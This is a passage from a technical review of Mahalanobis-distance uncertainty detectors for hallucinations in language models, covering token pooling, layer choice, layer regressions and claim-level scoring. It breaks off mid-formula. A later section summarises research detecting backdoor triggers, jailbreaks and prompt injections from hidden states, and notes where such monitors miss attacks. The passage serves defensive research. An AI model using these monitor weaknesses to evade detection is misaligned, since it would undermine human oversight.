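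It is unclear how much the order of averaging contributes by itself. Vazhentsev and colleagues plotted the raw per-token scores, but their discussion quantified only the effect of selection. On MMLU, ATMD beat mean-pooled MD even though responses have at most three tokens, which leaves little to average, so much of that gain probably came from the reference set. A cleaner test would fit a mean-pooled score to correct responses only, using either many more responses or fewer dimensions. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe selection only for the per-token scores, so their results support the combination of per-token scoring and selection more firmly than per-token scoring alone.

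### Mean-pooled distances on hallucination benchmarks

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. They used four benchmarks, for a total of 12 dataset-model pairs. In RAGTruth, human annotators marked statements that the supplied source text did not support. A language model judged the answers in the other three. PreciseWikiQA tests short factual answers, LongWiki tests long ones, and NonExistentRefusal tests whether the model notices that a question is about something that does not exist.

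The density detectors averaged the hidden states over the generated tokens and used each benchmark's training split as the reference set. MD and RMD each ranked among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 pairs, and RDE did so in 7.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled MD | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Mean-pooled RMD | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
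| Mean-pooled RDE | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| MSP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

*AUROC, averaged over the three models.*

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that these detectors measure how typical a response is, and that a hallucinated response can still be typical because the same model generated it. This gives good reason to expect an AUROC near 0.5, as on PreciseWikiQA. It does not explain an AUROC of 0.27, which means that hallucinated responses were usually closer to the reference mean than sound ones.

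One possible cause is a reference set made up mostly of errors. Across the 12 pairs, 57% to 96% of the evaluated responses were errors. If the training responses were similar, the detectors learned what a typical wrong response looks like, as in the bottom row of the contamination table. This cannot be the only cause, because PreciseWikiQA had a much higher error rate than RAGTruth, but its AUROCs were close to 0.5. On RAGTruth, response length probably contributed, since longer responses contained more hallucinations and mean-pooled distances tend to be higher for short responses.

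Reversing the MD score would sometimes improve it, but a user would need labelled examples from the same task and model to know when to do so. On RAGTruth, a reversed MD would have had an average AUROC of 0.73, higher than any of the 46 scores achieved. On NonExistentRefusal, MD had an AUROC of 0.18 with Llama 2 7B, 0.26 with Mistral and 0.60 with Llama 2 13B, so reversing it would help with the first two models and hurt with the third.

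These detectors also had few reference vectors. Each benchmark provided 1,000 training queries, while the models' hidden states have 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions. The results hint that this distorted the distances. Agnimo and colleagues also tested a hybrid score that averages the percentiles of MD and perplexity relative to their training-set values. Its AUROC was almost identical to that of perplexity alone in every pair. With Llama 2 13B on NonExistentRefusal, the AUROC was 0.25 for perplexity, 0.60 for MD, and 0.25 for the hybrid.

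An equal average of two percentiles should keep reproducing one of them only if the other barely varies. The MD percentile would be the same for nearly all test responses if their MD scores were all above, or all below, those of the training responses. A covariance matrix fitted to too few vectors can cause this, because it describes those vectors very differently from new ones. More reference responses alone might not have been enough, though, because RDE compresses the hidden states first and still had an AUROC of only 0.32 on RAGTruth.

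The results are strong evidence against mean pooling with an unfiltered reference set. They do not test ATMD, because none of the 46 scores averaged per-token distances and none of the density detectors used a reference set restricted to correct responses.

### One-token answers

When the whole answer is a single token, the last-token, per-token and mean-pooled scores all use the same hidden state, so the remaining choice is whether to include the question. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, tested this on MMLU with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the answer token's hidden states with an average over the question and the answer token, using about 100,000 training questions and 14,000 test questions.

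They turned the hidden states into an uncertainty score in two ways. The simpler one is a probe, a sparse linear regression trained to predict correctness from the raw activations. The other fits two Gaussian models for each coordinate of each layer, one on questions the language model answered correctly and one on questions it got wrong. Both predict the coordinate's change from one layer to the next, given the previous layer. The log ratio of the two probabilities shows which group the observed change fits better, and a sparse regression combines these log ratios into one score.

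| Model | MSP alone | Raw activations, answer token | Raw activations, question and answer | Likelihood ratios, answer token | Likelihood ratios, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.757 | 0.829 | 0.827 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 0.770 |

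*AUROC on MMLU. All scores based on hidden states also include MSP, which for a one-token answer is just the probability of that token.*

With raw activations, the answer token did better on all four models, though the difference was large only for Qwen3. The smaller differences on the other models may understate the effect of position, because every combined score includes MSP, which was already strong for Llama and Ministral. With likelihood ratios, the difference almost disappeared, even for Qwen3, where it fell from 0.072 to 0.002.

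One possible reason position matters less with the ratios is that they remove much of the variation between questions. An average over a long question mostly reflects its subject and wording, so the one answer token has little weight. Much of that content also appears in the previous layer's average, which the Gaussian models use to make their predictions. Looking only at what those predictions miss may therefore make weaker signs of a likely error easier to see. The averaged state may also carry information about how hard the question is, which does not depend on the answer token.

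The likelihood ratios are supervised, so these results do not apply directly to MD. They show that the best position can depend on how the score is computed from the hidden states. Comparing mean pooling with the answer token on raw activations alone may exaggerate how much information averaging destroys.

### Scoring the last token of longer answers

The comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues included EigenScore but not a last-token MD. EigenScore samples several answers to the same question and measures how widely their last-token hidden states spread. It needs no reference set, but it has to generate the extra answers.

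With Llama, EigenScore's PRR was between 0.37 and 0.62 on the three short-answer datasets, but never above 0.20 on the summaries or on the medical and TruthfulQA questions. This could be because the last token summarises short answers better than long ones, or it may be because long answers are harder to compare with each other. The second explanation would fit the results for semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of sampled answers without using hidden states and showed much the same pattern. GSM8k is an exception, since EigenScore reached 0.43 there despite the long worked solutions.

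PALE, a detector introduced by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, might seem to offer more direct evidence. It prompts a language model to write both truthful and hallucinated answers to the same questions, filters them for quality, and fits one Gaussian to the hidden states of each group. This avoids the need for human labels. The contrastive Mahalanobis score of a new answer with vector $z$ is

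$$\delta=\mathrm{MD}_{\text{hallucinated}}(z)-\mathrm{MD}_{\text{truthful}}(z)$$

This score is a sign-reversed RMD with truthful answers as the reference set and hallucinated answers as the background. Li and colleagues keep only the five leading directions of each group, so they need far fewer reference answers than they would to estimate a full covariance matrix. They report a 6.55% improvement over a competitive baseline.

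It is unclear which token position produced that result. PALE defines $z$ as the average of all tokens' hidden states, but its experimental settings name the last token of the combined question and answer. These are different detectors, so PALE cannot count as evidence for either position until someone establishes which one the experiments used. The sign of the score also needs checking. Li and colleagues interpret a high $\delta$ as indicating hallucination, but the formula implies the opposite. For example, an answer with an MD of 3 to the hallucinated group and 8 to the truthful group is closer to the hallucinated group, but its $\delta$ is 3 − 8 = −5.

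The last token has a clearer advantage when a model has been trained to classify text from that token's hidden state, as decoder-based classifiers typically are. In MOOD, a benchmark of alignment failures, last-token MD on a fine-tuned safety classifier beat both mean and maximum pooling. Fine-tuning such a classifier adjusts its attention weights so that information about, for example, a dangerous sentence early in the text reaches the last token. The other tokens' final-layer states don't affect the label, so fine-tuning doesn't train them to summarise the text, and averaging them in can dilute the signal.

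An ordinary language model gets no such training. The token after a response is often just an end-of-text marker, and the model can usually predict it whether or not the response was true.

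## Do middle layers work better than the final layer, and does combining layers help?

For per-token distances, a middle layer usually works better than the final one. In the same experiments, the final layer usually worked better for mean-pooled distances, but most of those scores were no better than chance, so they are a poor guide to choosing a layer. A regression on the distances from all layers often matches or beats the best single layer, without the user having to know in advance which layer that is. However, it needs labelled responses and is much less reliable on tasks outside its training data.

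### Layer curves for per-token and mean-pooled distances

Vazhentsev and colleagues computed each density score separately at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. ATMD mostly performed best at the middle layers. The exceptions were SamSum and MMLU with Gemma, where the last layer was best. The SamSum exception may mean little, because all the density scores performed about equally well on that dataset.

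Mean-pooled MD, RMD and RDE usually did best at the last layer. But in most cases the scores contained almost no information at any layer, so the last layer may have done best by chance.

Mean pooling can also work well at layers before the final one. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in mathematics, finance and engineering word problems while keeping the solution steps the same. They generated 1,000 variations of each of 100 templates per subject. For each template, they fitted a Gaussian to the averaged hidden states of up to 200 correct responses, then scored the remaining responses by their MD. With Llama 3.1 8B, they used layer 21 of 32, chosen after initial experiments. AUROC was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.74 for finance and 0.78 for engineering, compared with 0.44 to 0.48 for perplexity.

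This setup was unusually favourable to mean pooling. The reference set contained only correct responses to nearly the same problem, so an unusual average hidden state was more likely to indicate a mistake. A score that ignores hidden states, the length-adjusted number of word-level edits needed to reach the closest correct response, did almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.76. The mean-pooled distance may therefore have measured mainly how much a response differed from a standard solution, which most open-ended questions don't have.

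Still, the result supports the suspicion that unfiltered reference sets caused some of the problems with mean pooling. It also means the best layer may depend on both the reference set and the order of averaging.

### Why the final layer may suit per-token distances badly

Older detectors, such as the one by Ren and colleagues, had good reason to use the final layer. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) found that Mahalanobis distance on text classifiers worked best with the final layer alone. Training a classifier shapes its final layer to separate the known classes, so distances in that layer show how well a text fits them.

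The final layer of a decoder-only model is used to choose the next token. Next tokens vary widely between positions, so the hidden states at that layer probably have extra variance unrelated to errors. Suppose a mistake moves a hidden state by 3 units along some direction. If ordinary states have variance 1 in that direction at a middle layer, the move adds 9 to MD on average. If next-token information raises the variance to 4 at the final layer, the same move adds only 2.25.

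Averaging the states first removes most of this extra variance. If it is independent between tokens, averaging 50 tokens reduces it to $3/50=0.06$. This would explain why mean pooling loses less at the final layer, if the difference in the layer curves is real.

The final layer may also group states by next token, which a single Gaussian describes badly. For example, a model with a two-word vocabulary could have a hidden state with two coordinates, each the score of one word. Half of the reference states lie near $(3,0)$, where the model gives the first word a probability of 95%, and half lie near $(0,3)$, where it gives the second word 95%. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.3 per coordinate. The reference mean is $(1.5,1.5)$, where the model gives both words equal probability. A confident state at $(3,0)$ has an MD of about 1 and a nearly undecided state at $(1.6,1.4)$ has an MD of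 0.004, so MD would treat the undecided state as more typical.

The distance to the decision boundary gives the opposite ranking. The boundary is the line along which both words have the same score, and it lies 2.1 units from the confident state and 0.14 from the undecided one. For a real vocabulary, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, approximate the distance between a state $z$ and the boundary with an alternative token $c$ as

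$$D(z,c)=\frac{\left|(w_{\hat c}-w_c)^{\top}z+(b_{\hat c}-b_c)\right|}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert}$$

Here $\hat c$ is the highest-scoring token, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases that turn the final state into token scores. The method divides this distance by the state's distance from an estimated centre of the training data, then averages the result over alternatives and over the response's tokens.

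They also tested an alignment score, which measures how closely the direction from that centre to the state matches the direction of the highest-scoring token's weight vector. On multiple-choice commonsense questions with Llama 3.2 3B, the states for hallucinated answers were closer to decision boundaries and less aligned with the token weights.

| Score from the final layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 |
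| Alignment, centre estimated from training questions | 0.628 |
| Alignment, centre derived from the output weights | 0.661 |
| Boundary distance, all alternatives | 0.682 |
| Boundary distance, 1,000 alternatives | 0.692 |

These gains over perplexity are modest, but they show that the final layer contains signs of error that don't depend on distance from a reference mean. The alignment score did worse with a centre estimated from data than with one derived from the weights, which for this model is the origin. The comparison doesn't include MD, so it can't show directly how much MD misses.

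MSP is further evidence that the final layer can contain useful information even when MD performs poorly there. It depends on the hidden states only through that layer, yet it does very well on trivia questions.

The grouping explanation does not fit every result. MMLU answers are single letters, so their final-layer states should form the kind of groups in the example. Yet on MMLU, Gemma's ATMD did best at the last layer. Gemma's MSP was also much better on MMLU than Llama's, with a PRR of 0.78 compared with 0.41, so Gemma's final layer may separate right from wrong answers unusually well on this test.

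The choice of layer can matter much less for other scores. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) introduces a detector that uses kernel functions to measure how strongly internal representations depend on each other. Its performance varied little across all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B, with only a mild peak near the midpoint. The middle-layer peak of ATMD may therefore depend as much on how MD uses hidden states as on where the model stores information.

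### Why neighbouring layers give similar scores

If the best layer varies, a detector could use every layer, but neighbouring layers contain much the same information because each layer only adds an update to the hidden state it receives.

Suppose that each layer's update is independent of the incoming state and has a tenth of that state's variance in every direction. The MDs of one token at layers $k$ steps apart then have a correlation of $1.1^{-k}$, which is 0.91 for adjacent layers, 0.62 for layers five apart and 0.22 for layers sixteen apart. Real updates are neither independent nor of equal relative size, but nearby layers should still be more correlated than distant ones. *CrossHallu* (2026) describes adjacent layers as highly correlated and uses only every second layer.

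Nearly identical inputs make a regression unstable. If two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.91, the variance of each estimated weight is almost six times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. The regression might give one layer a large positive weight and its neighbour a large negative one. These weights nearly cancel on the training data but can produce erratic predictions when the two scores differ slightly more than usual.

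### SATMD and SATRMD step by step

Vazhentsev and colleagues combine the layers in a regression. SATMD uses the ATMD of every layer, and SATRMD uses the ATRMD. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the training prompts and responses into two parts.
2. On the first part, fit a mean and covariance at each layer, using only tokens from responses that pass the correctness check. SATRMD also needs a background mean and covariance for each layer.
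3. For each response in the second part, compute every token's distance at every layer and average over the tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 32 scores per response.
4. Reduce these scores to 10 principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums chosen to preserve as much of the variation as possible.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the negative of the response's quality from the 10 components.
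6. Refit the means and covariances on the whole training set, and keep the regression weights.

For a new response with components $p_1,\dots,p_{10}$, the uncertainty score is

$$U=b_0+\sum_{k=1}^{10}b_k\,p_k$$

The split prevents a misleading comparison. With the covariance formula used here, the average MD of the reference vectors is exactly $d$, or 4,096 for this model, because the Gaussian has been fitted to those very vectors. For new vectors from the same distribution, the expected MD is

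$$d\,\frac{N+1}{N-d-2}$$

With $N=20{,}000$ independent reference vectors, this is about 5,150. The reference set contains only correct responses, so if a regression were trained on the same data, the correct responses would be closer to the reference set than the wrong ones even if the two kinds did not differ. The regression would then rely on a gap that disappears on new responses.

The refit in step 6 gives better estimates but changes the scale of the distances. Doubling the reference set to 40,000 vectors lowers the expected MD of a new vector to about 4,560. This should do little harm to SATMD alone, because shrinking all distances by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. If the regression also includes the response's probability, the balance between the distances and the probability shifts slightly.

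The choice of 10 components is not critical. On most datasets 10 or 20 worked best, and results changed little once there were more than five. On CNN/DailyMail news summaries and TruthfulQA, two components did slightly better than any larger number. These tests used versions that also include MSP, which may have reduced the effect of changing the number of components. Even so, the results suggest that a few components capture most of the useful information in the 32 layer scores.

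### How much combining layers helps

SATMD and SATRMD often matched or beat the best single layer, which is a demanding comparison because a user would not normally know the best layer in advance. However, the regression has the advantage of being trained on quality labels. A user could use the same labels to pick one layer on the second part of the training data, but Vazhentsev and colleagues do not include this simpler option in their ranking. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from combining layers rather than from having labels to choose between them.

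Adding MSP helps more consistently, either by giving the regression the response's probability as an eleventh input or by using a hybrid score called HUQ. HUQ ranks responses by MSP alone when their distance-based score is low, and by a weighted average of the MSP and distance-based rankings otherwise. Its thresholds and weight also come from the second part of the training data.

| Version | Mean rank, Llama 3.1 8B | Mean rank, Gemma 2 9B |
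|---|---|---|
| SATMD | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| SATRMD | 3.69 | 3.94 |
| HUQ with SATMD | 4.56 | 3.75 |
| HUQ with SATRMD | 2.94 | 3.06 |
| SATMD + MSP | 2.50 | 3.44 |
| SATRMD + MSP | 2.56 | 2.56 |

*Ranks among these six versions, averaged over 16 combinations of dataset and quality measure. Lower is better.*

Combining the distances with MSP can help because which of the two is more informative depends on the task. With Llama, SATRMD without MSP had a higher PRR than MSP in 10 of the 16 combinations, including all those on XSum summaries, PubMedQA and MedQUAD. MSP did better on the three short-answer datasets, most clearly on TriviaQA. With Gemma, SATRMD had a higher PRR than MSP in 11 combinations, but MSP again did better on all three short-answer datasets.

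In a wider comparison of 14 methods, SATRMD with MSP had the best mean rank on both models, 2.94 on Llama and 3.31 on Gemma, compared with 7.81 and 8.81 for MSP alone. SAPLMA, a probe trained on hidden states from the middle layer, ranked between the two, at 5.50 and 5.19.

Subtracting a background helps less consistently than one would expect from the mean ranks. With Llama, SATRMD beat SATMD in 12 of the 16 combinations. With Gemma, each did better in eight, though some of SATRMD's leads were very large. On MedQUAD, with word overlap as the quality measure, SATRMD's PRR was 0.61, while SATMD's was below zero. SATMD did better with Gemma on GSM8k and MMLU, so RMD seems to prevent some bad failures but reduce accuracy elsewhere.

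The best layer for trained probes also varies by model, and averaging several good layers added at most 0.0086 AUROC in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026).

For MD, combining the hidden states themselves is harder to justify than combining their distances. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, concatenating or averaging the layers made MD worse, possibly because the combined vectors fit a Gaussian less well. Concatenation also makes the covariance matrix impractically large. Joining all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B gives vectors of 131,072 numbers, so the covariance matrix would take about 69 GB and need more than 131,072 reference vectors to be invertible.

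### What happens on tasks outside the training data

To test whether the regression transfers to new tasks, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on all datasets except one and tested it on the one left out. They used 400 training examples from each of the other datasets, with quality labels from AlignScore. They report results for five left-out datasets with Llama.

| Left-out dataset and quality measure | MSP | HUQ with SATRMD | SATRMD + MSP | SATRMD + MSP when trained on the same dataset |
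|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum, word overlap | 0.452 | 0.413 | 0.207 | 0.383 |
| SamSum, AlignScore | 0.218 | 0.229 | 0.314 | 0.408 |
| MedQUAD, word overlap | 0.297 | 0.293 | 0.304 | 0.466 |
| MedQUAD, AlignScore | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.304 | 0.575 |
| TruthfulQA, AlignScore | 0.277 | 0.283 | 0.122 | 0.353 |
| SciQ, AlignScore | 0.582 | 0.644 | 0.598 | 0.542 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 0.405 | 0.770 | 0.681 | 0.816 |

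*PRR. Higher is better.*

SATRMD with MSP lost accuracy on every left-out dataset except SciQ. On TruthfulQA, its PRR fell from 0.353 to 0.122, less than half the PRR of MSP alone. In this test, both the Gaussians and the regression weights came from other tasks, so an unsuitable reference set, unsuitable layer weights, or both could have caused the drop.

HUQ had the best mean rank of the eight methods, at 1.71, compared with 2.29 for MSP and 3.00 for SATRMD with MSP. But in five of the seven rows it is within 0.04 of MSP, and in four of those within about 0.01, so its apparent robustness may come largely from falling back on MSP. The clear exception is MMLU, where HUQ improved on MSP by 0.365 even though none of its training tasks was multiple-choice. The distances must have helped there, but one dataset is weak evidence that they generally transfer.

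Collecting some labelled responses from the target task may work better. On all datasets except SamSum and MedQUAD, 200 to 500 training examples gave results only slightly below those with the full 2,000 to 5,000. On MedQUAD, GSM8k and MMLU, fewer than 200 examples were enough to beat MSP by a wide margin.

### Running time and storage

Scoring every layer adds little time on Llama 3.1 8B, 5.3% for HUQ with SATRMD and 7.6% for SATRMD with MSP. The two methods require almost the same computation, so the difference is probably measurement noise.

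A rough count of operations shows why the overhead is small. With the inverse covariance computed in advance, one MD takes about $4{,}096^2$ multiplications, or 17 million. RMD across 32 layers needs 64 distances per token, or about 1.1 billion multiplications. The model itself performs about 8 billion multiplications per token, which suggests an overhead of around 13%. The measured overhead is lower, probably because a computer can process the distances for many tokens at once, whereas the model must generate tokens one by one.

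Storage is a bigger cost. A covariance matrix for hidden states of 4,096 numbers has $4{,}096^2$ entries. At 4 bytes each, that comes to 67 MB per layer, and for 32 layers:

$$32\times4{,}096^2\times4\text{ bytes}\approx2.1\text{ GB}$$

RMD doubles this to 4.3 GB because every layer also needs a background matrix. The model's weights take about 16 GB at 2 bytes each, so the detector increases memory use by roughly a quarter. Each set of means takes only about half a megabyte.

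Storage grows with the square of the hidden-state size. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so the same calculation gives 21 GB for MD and 43 GB for RMD. Using every second layer would halve these figures, probably with little loss of performance, because neighbouring layers overlap so much. Covariance matrices are also symmetric, so only half of each needs to be stored. A single layer of the 8-billion-parameter model needs only 67 MB for MD, or 134 MB for RMD.

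### Layer findings for other anomalies

Studies of other unusual behaviour also find that the most useful depth varies between models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted a Gaussian at each layer to easy examples of normal behaviour, then used Mahalanobis distance to distinguish normal from faulty behaviour on harder questions with new names.

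Their detailed results for MD list layer 10 as the best single layer for Llama and layer 25 for Mistral. Each model's listed layer stays the same across tasks, even where the combined score was higher, so they seem to have chosen it once per model rather than separately for each task. On three arithmetic tasks with Llama, combining all layers did about as well as layer 10 and better than a typical layer.

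| Task | Average AUROC of single layers | Layer 10 | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.925 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Multiplication | 0.936 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

MD was much less reliable on other subjects, and its mean AUROC over all tasks was 0.74 for Llama and 0.82 for Mistral. In preliminary experiments, Johnston and colleagues found that a simplified RMD did poorly compared with MD. Subtracting a background may therefore help with low-quality answers but not with every kind of anomaly.

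In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt activates. They measured how unusual the change in the last prompt token's hidden state was from each layer to the next. Their version of MD ignores correlations between coordinates, so each layer needs only a mean and a standard deviation per coordinate. For a 32-layer model with 4,096 coordinates per layer, that takes about 1 MB instead of 2.1 GB. They tested 14 combinations of attack and task on each of four models.

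| Model | Best layer in the early third | Best layer in the middle third | Best layer in the late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 4 | 10 |

*Number of backdoor combinations, out of 14 per model.*

The best depth also depended on the type of attack. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, stood out most in layers 0 to 5. Prompt injections, instructions hidden in material the model processes, stood out in layers 9 to 25. Min and colleagues combine the layers by computing a second MD on the vector of layer scores. This accounts for the correlation between neighbouring layers and requires no labelled attacks. But combining layers can weaken a signal that is strong at only a few depths. For one backdoor in Qwen2.5 14B, the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.989, yet the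 combined detector missed 10% of the attacks.

A layer that works for one kind of anomaly may not work for another, even in the same model. Gemma 2 9B's backdoors were easiest to detect in late layers, whereas ATMD ranked the model's answers best in the middle layers on nearly every dataset. The two scores measure different things at different tokens, so the kind of anomaly may not be the only reason the best layers differ. But Min and colleagues doubt that their score would detect hallucinations, because they expect hallucinations to scatter hidden states more without moving them in a consistent direction.

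## Can density scores tell which claims in a long answer are false?

Density scores can help identify false claims in a long answer to some extent, but they are weak on their own. On text from Mistral 7B, the supervised distance score SATRMD did slightly better than the plain probability of a claim's words, but clearly worse than claim-conditioned probability (CCP), a refined version of that probability. Combining SATRMD with CCP worked better than either alone. These results come from one test of one model. The strongest recent detectors for single claims or names are trained classifiers, not density detectors.

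### From a long answer to scored claims

A biography can contain dozens of claims, most of them true, so one score for the whole text doesn't tell a reader which claims to check. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, built a pipeline that scores each claim separately:

1. Ask a model for biographies of 100 famous people, with at most 256 tokens each, and drop any unfinished last sentence.
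2. Have GPT-4 split each biography into short statements that each make one checkable assertion.
3. Give a language model each claim with its source sentence, and ask it to list, in order, the words that help derive the claim. Then find those words in the original text.
4. Label each claim with FactScore, an automated fact-checker that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks ChatGPT whether they support the claim.
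5. Combine the uncertainty scores of the claim's words into one score.

Labels are needed only to evaluate or train a detector. In use, the pipeline compares each claim's score with a threshold chosen on validation data.

The mapping in step 3 sometimes fails. For Vicuna 13B, about 5% of claims had no match, because ChatGPT declined to answer or listed words that were not in the text. Fadeeva and colleagues left these claims out of the evaluation, but a user would get no score for them.

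The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and died in Paris" contains two claims, a true one about her birth and a false one about her death. The numbers below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Word | Claim | Probability | CCP | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | both | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Curie | both | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| was | birth | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| born | birth | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
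| in | birth | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Warsaw | birth | 0.9 | 0.98 | 2 |
| and | neither | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| died | death | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| in | death | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris | death | 0.6 | 0.75 | 9 |

The simplest claim score is the average distance of the claim's tokens. The average is 1 for the six tokens of the birth claim and 3 for the five tokens of the death claim.

"Marie" and "Curie" count towards both claims. Both words come before either place name, so their hidden states cannot reflect a mistake about the places, and including them brings the two averages closer together. Without them, the averages would be 0.75 and 4.

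The death claim's tokens are not adjacent, so its average skips "was born in Warsaw and". The mapping doesn't remove the influence of the skipped words, though, because attention can carry information from them into the hidden state at "Paris". If "Warsaw" were the mistake, it might raise the distance at "Paris" and make a true claim about her death look doubtful.

When the pipeline highlights doubtful text, it skips words that belong to both a reliable and an unreliable claim, so a reader would see only "died in Paris" highlighted.

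### Claim-conditioned probability

Maximum claim probability, the claim-level version of MSP, multiplies the probabilities of the claim's words and subtracts the product from 1. In the example, this gives an uncertainty of 0.76 for the birth claim and 0.78 for the death claim, so it barely separates them.

Much of a model's uncertainty about the next token has nothing to do with facts. After "Marie Curie was", the model might have continued with "a physicist" instead of "born". Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which claim to make next, about how to word it, and about the fact itself. Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP) is designed to measure only uncertainty about the fact.

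For each word, CCP takes the model's ten most probable options and substitutes each one into the claim. A separate language model then judges whether the new version entails the original, contradicts it, or does neither. The word's score is

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x)=\frac{\text{probability of options that entail the original}}{\text{probability of options that entail or contradict it}}$$

Suppose the options after "died in" include "Paris" with probability 0.6, "Passy" with 0.2 and "France" with 0.1. "Passy" contradicts "Paris", so it counts against it. Dying in France neither implies nor rules out dying in Paris, so the calculation excludes "France". The CCP of "Paris" is therefore $0.6/(0.6+0.2)=0.75$. The calculation also excludes the alternatives to "died", such as "moved" or "studied", because they would start a different claim, so "died" gets a CCP of 1. Function words such as "in" always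 get 1.

A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its words' CCPs, which is about 0.02 for the birth claim and 0.25 for the death claim. On 3,824 claims from Mistral 7B, of which FactScore marked 29% as unsupported, CCP had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.59 for maximum claim probability.

CCP works better when it skips words that aren't part of the claim. For example, it compares "Marie Curie died in Passy" with "Marie Curie died in Paris", leaving out the words about her birth. When Fadeeva and colleagues included everything in the sentence up to the word in question, CCP's AUROC on Vicuna 13B fell from 0.66 to 0.59. A density detector can't skip words this way, because each hidden state already mixes in the earlier text.

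### The test on Mistral 7B

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested SATRMD, alone and combined with CCP, on claims from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. Besides AUROC, they report PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A random score gets a PR-AUC equal to the share of false claims in the data.

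| Score | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, a probe on hidden states | 0.489 | 0.166 |
| Maximum claim probability | 0.620 | 0.271 |
| P(True) | 0.638 | 0.276 |
| SATRMD | 0.647 | 0.275 |
| CCP | 0.716 | 0.388 |
| SATRMD and CCP in a regression | 0.739 | 0.414 |
| SATRMD and CCP in a hybrid rank score | 0.750 | 0.410 |

P(True) asks the model itself whether a claim is true. It needs no training, yet it did about as well as the supervised SATRMD.

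Vazhentsev and colleagues do not state how many claims the test contained or who labelled them. They ran their experiments in LM-Polygraph, a software framework for uncertainty scores, and the claims probably came from its benchmark. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes that benchmark, in which the same version of Mistral wrote biographies and GPT-4 labelled the claims in them. In a sample of 97 claims, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 98% of the time, and 16.5% of the claims were false.

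The test results fit this explanation. SAPLMA performed at chance level, so its PR-AUC of 0.166 suggests that about one claim in six was false. That share matches the benchmark sample and is far below the 29% in the Mistral data that FactScore labelled. If GPT-4 did supply the labels, they were probably quite accurate. FactScore, by comparison, agreed with human annotators on only 77% of a sample of Vicuna's claims.

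It is also unclear how Vazhentsev and colleagues built the reference set for this test. Selecting only correct responses, as they did before, is difficult with long biographies. Mistral's biographies in the FactScore data contained about 38 claims each. If each claim has a one-in-six chance of being false, independently of the others, only about one biography in 1,000 would be entirely correct.

Keeping only the tokens from supported claims is harder when true and false claims share tokens. In "Marie Curie died in Paris, where she is buried", the name belongs to a true claim about her burial and a false one about her death. Keeping the name seems harmless because it comes before the mistake. "Paris" could also belong to both claims, but its hidden state might carry signs of the error.

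### How the hybrid score works

The hybrid score is HUQ from the whole-response experiments, with CCP in place of MSP. Let $u_1$ be a claim's uncertainty according to CCP and $u_2$ its SATRMD score. HUQ needs a set $D$ of calibration claims, a threshold for each score, and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. $R(u,D)$ is the rank of a score among the calibration claims, and $D_{\text{near}}$ contains only the calibration claims whose SATRMD is at or below its threshold $\delta_2$. The score is

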